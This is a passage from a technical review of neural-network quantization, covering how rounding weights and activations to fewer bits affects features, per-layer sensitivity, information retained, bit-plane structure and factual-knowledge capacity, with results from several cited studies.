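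The models' written answers contained almost no trace of which of the three versions had produced them. A probe trained on the 16-bit model's activations as that model processed the answers identified the correct version just under 40% of the time. For Gemma-3-27B, it recognised 48% of the 4-bit answers. Comparing answers made the trace easier to find. A model trained on all three versions' answers to the same question picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time, but still confused the other two.

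The fingerprint also depends on the rounding method. Izawa and colleagues trained a shared LoRA adapter that let the models output their own bit width with 100% accuracy after GPTQ rounding in groups of 128. The 8-bit copies made with AWQ or plain rounding always output 16 bits instead, and changing the GPTQ group size also sharply reduced accuracy. The adapter had learned particular error patterns rather than a general sign of low precision. Without this training, the models' answers were unreliable.

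A probe can distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit activations almost perfectly, even though the two versions of the model produce nearly indistinguishable text. Researchers studying features therefore can't assume that a difference matters to the output just because a probe detects it clearly.

### Was the lost feature important?

If rounding blurs a feature but test scores don't drop, the network may not have needed the feature, or the tests may have missed the damage. Damage to a rare feature is easy to miss in an average. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, and without it the right token is 2.7 times less likely each time, which increases the loss there by 1 nat. The average loss over the whole text rises by only 0.001 nats, which raises perplexity by 0.1%. A user who asks about the subject that the feature represents could still notice a large difference.

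Correlation alone can't settle the question. Duan cites a pruning study by Borobia and colleagues in which a feature's survival didn't necessarily predict how much the model depended on it. Duan says causal tests are the next step.

One such test is to remove the feature from the full-precision model, on text where it is normally active, and compare the effect with that of removing random features of similar strength. Dettmers and colleagues ran a similar test on outlier dimensions, but their random dimensions had much smaller values. If removing the feature hardly changes the output, the feature was probably unimportant for that text, but other features may also have compensated for its removal. This is plausible in a model like Phi-2, which has hundreds of thousands of closely correlated neuron pairs. Removing related features together would check for this.

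If removing the feature changes the output, the next test is to put its full-precision values back into the rounded model, as Zhou and colleagues did with whole activations. If this restores answers that rounding had changed, the feature was important and the usual scores failed to detect its loss. If nothing changes, either the rounded feature still worked or the later layers can no longer use it. Amplifying the feature by the same amount in the original and rounded models would distinguish these cases, because a working feature should push both outputs in the same direction.

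## Which layers and which bits carry what a network has learned

Researchers can also use bit width to estimate how much precision a network needs. They round its values to fewer and fewer bits and note the point at which its behaviour breaks down. They can do this for the whole network, a single layer or one kind of knowledge.

If a 4-bit copy behaves like the original, 4 bits per weight are enough. If it doesn't, 4 bits might still be enough with a different way of rounding.

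### Networks that work with binary weights

Some image classifiers keep working when only the sign of each weight is kept. Merolla, Appuswamy and colleagues (2016), in *Deep neural networks are robust to weight binarization and other non-linear distortions*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways and then tested each one with full-precision, binary and ternary weights. Binary rounding replaced each weight with +α or −α, where α is the largest absolute weight in the layer. Ternary rounding did the same, except that it set weights with an absolute value below α/2 to zero. The table shows the error rates.

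| Training | Full precision | Binary | Ternary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.35% | 14.92% | 90.0% |
| Clipped weights | 9.97% | 11.32% | 11.2% |
| Clipped, with binary weights during training | 10.64% | 9.95% | 10.4% |
| Clipped, with randomly distorted weights during training | 10.3% | 10.6% | 10.2% |

Clipping keeps every weight within a fixed range after each training step. By itself, it cut the binary error from 14.92% to 11.32%. Training with distorted weights reduced the error further, and distortions other than rounding also worked. In the last row, the program divided each weight's size by α and raised the result to a power between 0 and 2, chosen at random for each batch of images.

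These networks also tolerated noise. One trained with randomly binarized weights had an error rate of only 11% after Merolla and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.55α. They converted this noise level to 0.68 bits per weight with the formula ½ log₂(1 + S/N), where S and N are the mean squares of the weights and the noise. At 0.68 bits, the noise is about 80% as large as the weights.

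Networks with similar accuracy weren't always similarly robust. A downloaded network with an error rate of 10.4% did much worse under the same noise than Merolla and colleagues' own ordinary network. They suspect that tuning a network for the best score often makes it fragile, and that theirs was more robust because they had chosen its settings while training with distorted weights. But the downloaded network also had a different design, so this comparison can't establish the cause. Merolla and colleagues also recalculated the network's batch normalization, which rescales the activations, after each distortion, and this may have repaired some of the damage.

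The ordinary network worked when its weights were rounded to two values but did no better than guessing with three. A few large weights probably made α so large that most of the others were below α/2 and became zero, whereas binary rounding would have kept their signs. The choice of values can therefore matter more than how many there are.

### Rounding one layer at a time

Researchers use a layer sweep to look for the parts of a network that need the most precision. They round one layer, record the loss of accuracy, restore the layer and repeat this for the next. Rounding all the layers before or after a certain point shows how the errors build up.

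Frank and Ardis (2025), in *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization*, ran such sweeps on networks they had trained to withstand rounding or to fail under it. They paired each classifier with a policy, a small network that takes an image and sets a bit width for each layer's activations. These widths ranged from 3 to 10 bits and had to add up to a fixed total, while the weights stayed at 16 bits. Frank and Ardis trained each pair either to keep its answers after rounding or to change them, and in both cases to stay accurate at full precision.

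On photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, several of the pairs trained to fail lost 10% to 65% in accuracy. The paper reports that the robust pairs lost under 2%, which is true of 22 of the 27 robust pairs in its results. The largest loss among the other five was 4.9 points.

The clearest comparison uses two copies of ResNet18 with accuracies of 88.2% and 88.1% at full precision. Frank and Ardis tested each copy with both policies and with random bit widths, always averaging 6.5 bits per layer. They also tested the network that both copies came from.

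| Bit widths chosen by | Starting network | Robust network | Brittle network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network's policy | 87.9% | 88.0% | 87.1% |
| Random choice | 87.8% | 88.1% | 82.5% |
| Brittle network's policy | 87.7% | 87.7% | 63.7% |

The brittle network's accuracy varied by more than 23 points at the same average bit width, depending on how the bits were divided among layers. The starting network lost less than half a point under every allocation policy. The experiment therefore shows how fragile a network can become through training, but ordinary networks may be much sturdier.

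The layers sensitive to rounding were in different places in different networks. In ResNet18, the damage began about three quarters of the way through, and in RegNetX, another classifier, in roughly the last tenth. In MobileNetV4, a network designed for phones, it came from the early layers. Rounding a single critical layer caused a large loss.

A sensitive layer doesn't necessarily hold more of what the network has learned. In two of the brittle ResNet18's critical layers, rounding increased the share of activations at or near zero by 15% to 20%, probably because a few large activations had widened the grid, as outlier features do in language models. Repeating the sweep with a narrower, clipped range would show whether the layer needs more bits or only a better grid.

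### How much information the later layers keep

A drop in accuracy shows the final effect of rounding a layer, but not what the layers after it lost. Akbulut, Shalby and colleagues (2025), in *InfoQ*, measure this loss with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(U; V) = Σ p(u, v) × log [p(u, v) / (p(u) × p(v))]

The sum is over all pairs of values, and becomes an integral for continuous quantities. If U and V are independent, p(u, v) equals p(u) × p(v), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero.

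Suppose half of the images show cats and half show dogs, and a layer's output indicates the right animal 90% of the time for each. The output then carries 0.53 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1 bit. If rounding an earlier layer lowers this accuracy to 80% for each, the information falls to 0.28 bits.

InfoQ starts with a network that has 8 bits in every layer. It rounds one layer to fewer bits, runs a small set of images through the network, and measures the change in later layers' information about the input image and about the label.

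Measuring mutual information directly is impractical. An unrounded network computes its activations exactly from the image, so in theory they can share infinite information with it. Estimates for long lists of activations also need enormous numbers of images. Akbulut and colleagues therefore use another network to compress each image into a shorter list of numbers. They then take a random weighted sum of this list and another of the activations, estimate how much information the two sums share, and average the result over many such pairs. This average is a substitute for mutual information.

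The changes in information correlated with the loss of accuracy. Label information predicted the loss better near the end of the network, while image information predicted it better in the middle. But Akbulut and colleagues chose to measure at layers where the correlation with accuracy loss was above 0.70, which partly explains the close match.

Their results from assigning bits are better evidence. They gave more bits to layers with high sensitivity scores and fewer to the rest. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy by up to 1% over existing methods, with MobileNetV2 compressed 14 times and ResNet18 10.66 times. The search needed about a hundredth as much data as leading alternatives. However, the search adds up the scores of separate layers, so it doesn't account for errors in two layers that cancel or reinforce each other.

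A small change in a network's predictions also limits how much their information about the input can change. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, prove this using total variation, the measure that predicted flips so well in language models. They consider a class drawn at random according to the network's predicted probabilities. Its mutual information with the input is the entropy of the class overall minus its average entropy once the input is known. If the average total variation is ε and there are M classes, each of these entropies can change by at most:

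h(ε) + ε × ln(M − 1), where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

The information can therefore change by at most twice this amount. The formula applies when ε is no more than 1 − 1/M. With 50 classes, the change is at most 0.19 nats for an average total variation of 1%, and at most 1.43 nats for 10%. Such predictions can carry at most ln 50, or 3.91 nats, of information.

Rounding can change a network's predictions a lot without destroying information. If it made the network call every cat a dog and every dog a cat, the answers would still distinguish the images as well as before, but every correct answer would become wrong. Information measures alone therefore can't show that a rounded network still works.

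Liu and Zhu also estimated this information for a ResNet-50 that identifies people by their palmprints. It changed little at 8 and 6 bits. At 4 bits, it fell from 3.77 nats, enough to tell apart about 43 equally common people, to 3.25 nats (about 26 people) when they rounded only the weights, and to 2.66 nats (about 14 people) when they rounded the activations too.

Rounding the weights can also increase the information that a network's output gives about its input. Applying a fixed rounding rule to the output cannot add information, but rounding the weights changes the calculation that produces the output. For example, a network that outputs "no" for every input gives no information about its input, but a slight change in its weights might make it output "yes" for some inputs.

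### The structure in a weight's higher bits

Each bit of a stored weight narrows down the weight's value. On the 4-bit grid from the first section, which runs from −0.30 to 0.45 in steps of 0.05, a weight of 0.35 has code 13, which is 1101 in binary (8 + 4 + 0 + 1).

| Bits known | Possible codes | Possible weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 15 | 0.10 to 0.45 |
| 11 | 12 to 15 | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| 110 | 12 or 13 | 0.30 or 0.35 |
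| 1101 | 13 | 0.35 |

A bit-plane consists of the bits at one position in every weight's code. The four weights in the first section's example have the codes 0000, 0101, 1000 and 1111, so their highest bit-plane is 0, 0, 1, 1 and their lowest is 0, 1, 0, 1.

In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for structure in each bit-plane by estimating its algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce it. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but printing the results of a million coin flips normally takes a program about as long as the list of results.

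No method can calculate this length exactly for every object. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues cut each plane into blocks of 4 × 4 bits and look up each block in a table. The table comes from simulations of many small Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, and a pattern that these machines produce often counts as simple. The complexity of a plane is:

complexity = Σ (table value of the block + log₂ of the number of times it occurs)

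The sum includes each distinct block once. The researchers add the sums for the planes and divide the total by the total for random weights, so 100% means no detectable structure.

In 100 trained image models with up to 100 million parameters, the highest of eight bit planes had the most structure and the lower ones had none. In five ImageNet classifiers split into 16 planes, the structure was mainly in the top five planes. These classifiers also kept most of their accuracy with weights rounded to between 4 and 6 bits, which fits the idea that the lower planes are expendable.

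The structure seems to come from learning. Small classifiers trained on more images were more accurate and had less complex weights. When one of them began to overfit, fitting its training images at the expense of new ones, its weights became more complex again.

The estimate treats the planes as independent, so it counts twice any pattern that two planes share and may overestimate the complexity. It also captures only patterns that fit inside a block. Once a very large layer contains nearly all of the 65,536 possible blocks, only how often each one occurs can still affect the estimate.

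Structure in the highest bit plane need not reflect anything the network has learned. One very large positive weight can stretch the quantization grid so that nearly all the other weights fall in its lower half and have the same first bit. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found that clipping extreme weights made little difference to the trends in their small classifiers. Shuffling the weights within each trained layer would be a more direct test, because it keeps their values but destroys their arrangement.

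A bit plane that looks random may contain useful information. A list of memorized telephone numbers, for example, looks random, and no short program can reproduce it. To find out whether low-order bits hold facts, researchers need to count the facts a network loses after rounding.

### How many facts each parameter stores

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made this count possible by training models on invented biographies. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender at random, so they knew how much information the biographies contained. The six facts amount to 47.6 bits per person, and the names add a few more.

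The probabilities a model gives to the right answers show how many of these bits it has learned. A model that gives each of the 200 possible birth cities the same probability has learned nothing about where a person was born. A model that gives the right city a probability of 100% has learned log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, and one that gives it 50% has learned 6.6 bits. The model's capacity is the total number of bits it has learned about all the people, divided by its number of parameters.

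Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at most about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits with GPTQ had almost no effect on the 2-bit maximum, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

A network that needs more than 4 bits per weight under GPTQ may therefore store only 2 bits of facts in each weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, so the 2-bit figure isn't a universal limit.

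Facts don't seem to be stored in only one kind of layer. Language models normally alternate attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token separately. Models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained without any MLP layers stored nearly as much as models with them when each fact appeared 1,000 times. In a preliminary test on nearly full models, removing the last layer could destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. The damage from a layer sweep therefore doesn't directly measure how much each layer stores.

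The loss at 4 bits depends greatly on the quantization method. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) repeated the biography test with models of about 25 million parameters and compared post-training quantization with quantization-aware training. The 16-bit models stored 1.72 bits per parameter.

| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding after training | 1.71 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
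| GPTQ after training | 1.67 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| AWQ after training | 1.67 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Rounding during training | 1.59 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

4-bit weights can thus hold at least seven times as much knowledge as GPTQ left in them. A different learning-rate schedule raised the figure from 1.00 to 1.23. The GPTQ result is also far below the 0.7 that Allen-Zhu and Li found with the same method, perhaps because the models, the grids or the amount of knowledge in the training data differed.

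Both studies filled their models to capacity, which probably makes those models unusually sensitive to quantization. In the unlearning experiments, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model kept most of its memory of the Harry Potter novels when quantized to 4 bits.

A network can have a measured capacity of zero and still retain some facts, because the measure subtracts heavily for confident mistakes and a few very bad predictions can cancel out many good ones. This happened when Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models with ternary weights. Capacity first rose and then collapsed to an average of 0.155. In the collapsed models they examined token by token, the extra error came entirely from the birth month, which the models had never learned to predict. Predictions of the names and the birth day and year were as good as before. Two similar models trained on data without the month reached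 0.365 and 0.387. Changing the learning-rate schedule instead gave an average of 0.412.

Quantization may erase rare knowledge first, since facts that appear less often in training take up less capacity. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small language models still write rare words that they can no longer define, and suggests that models store rare words with less redundancy. *Linger and Lose* doesn't test whether rare knowledge is lost first.

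### Longer training and flat minima

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) reported that post-training quantization does more damage to language models trained on more text. One possible reason is that longer training stores more knowledge in the same weights, which makes the model less tolerant of rounding errors.

A later paper, *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), found that the peak learning rate and the shape of its schedule affected rounding error more than the length of training did. It compared models with 160 million parameters trained on different amounts of text. The error varied with the amount of text under a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training. The link was weaker under a schedule that keeps the rate constant and lowers it only near the end.

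A test on OLMo2-7B, a larger open model, gave a similar result. The researchers trained it on 250 billion tokens at four learning rates, then lowered the rate over another 50 billion. Higher rates led to less damage from rounding, even among models that predicted text equally well. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also cite 2026 work by Watts and colleagues, in which a higher peak rate or a shorter final decay made models less sensitive to 4-bit rounding. Longer training can therefore coincide with greater sensitivity without being its main cause.

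Flat minima are one possible explanation. A minimum is a point where any small change to the weights increases the loss, and it is flat if the loss rises slowly around it. The formula from the account of fragile unlearning, ½ × F × d², implies that rounding should do less harm where the curvature F is small.

A high learning rate prevents training from settling in sharp minima. Suppose the loss for a single weight w is ½ × F × w², where F is the curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηF) × w at each step. If F is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore rules out curvatures above 200, and lowering the rate to 0.001 raises that limit to 2,000. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight, so the exact limit differs, but the same reasoning could explain why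 sensitivity increases when the learning rate falls.

Flatness alone can't predict the damage from rounding. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues note that curvature can change while a network's function stays the same. If two layers are joined by neurons that output either zero or the score itself, doubling all the weights in the first layer and halving all those in the second leaves the output unchanged. The curvature for the second layer's weights becomes four times as large because their inputs have doubled, so the minimum looks sharper. But their grid spacing and rounding errors are halved, so F × d² stays the same and the rounded network gives the same answers as before.

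The formula also holds only for small changes to the weights, and rounding to 2 or 3 bits may move them too far for it to apply. Methods that use curvature to assign bits usually treat each layer separately, so Akbulut and colleagues measured the effect on later layers instead.

The same rescaling of weights shows why a network's breaking point can't measure the precision its function needs. If the weights leading into only one neuron are doubled and those leading out of it are halved, the network still computes the same function. But the doubled weights may widen the spacing of the grid they share with other neurons' weights, which increases the rounding errors in all of them. Two networks that give identical answers at full precision can therefore break at different bit widths. The lowest bit width at which any method works is only an upper limit on what the network needs, because a better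 quantizer may work with fewer bits.
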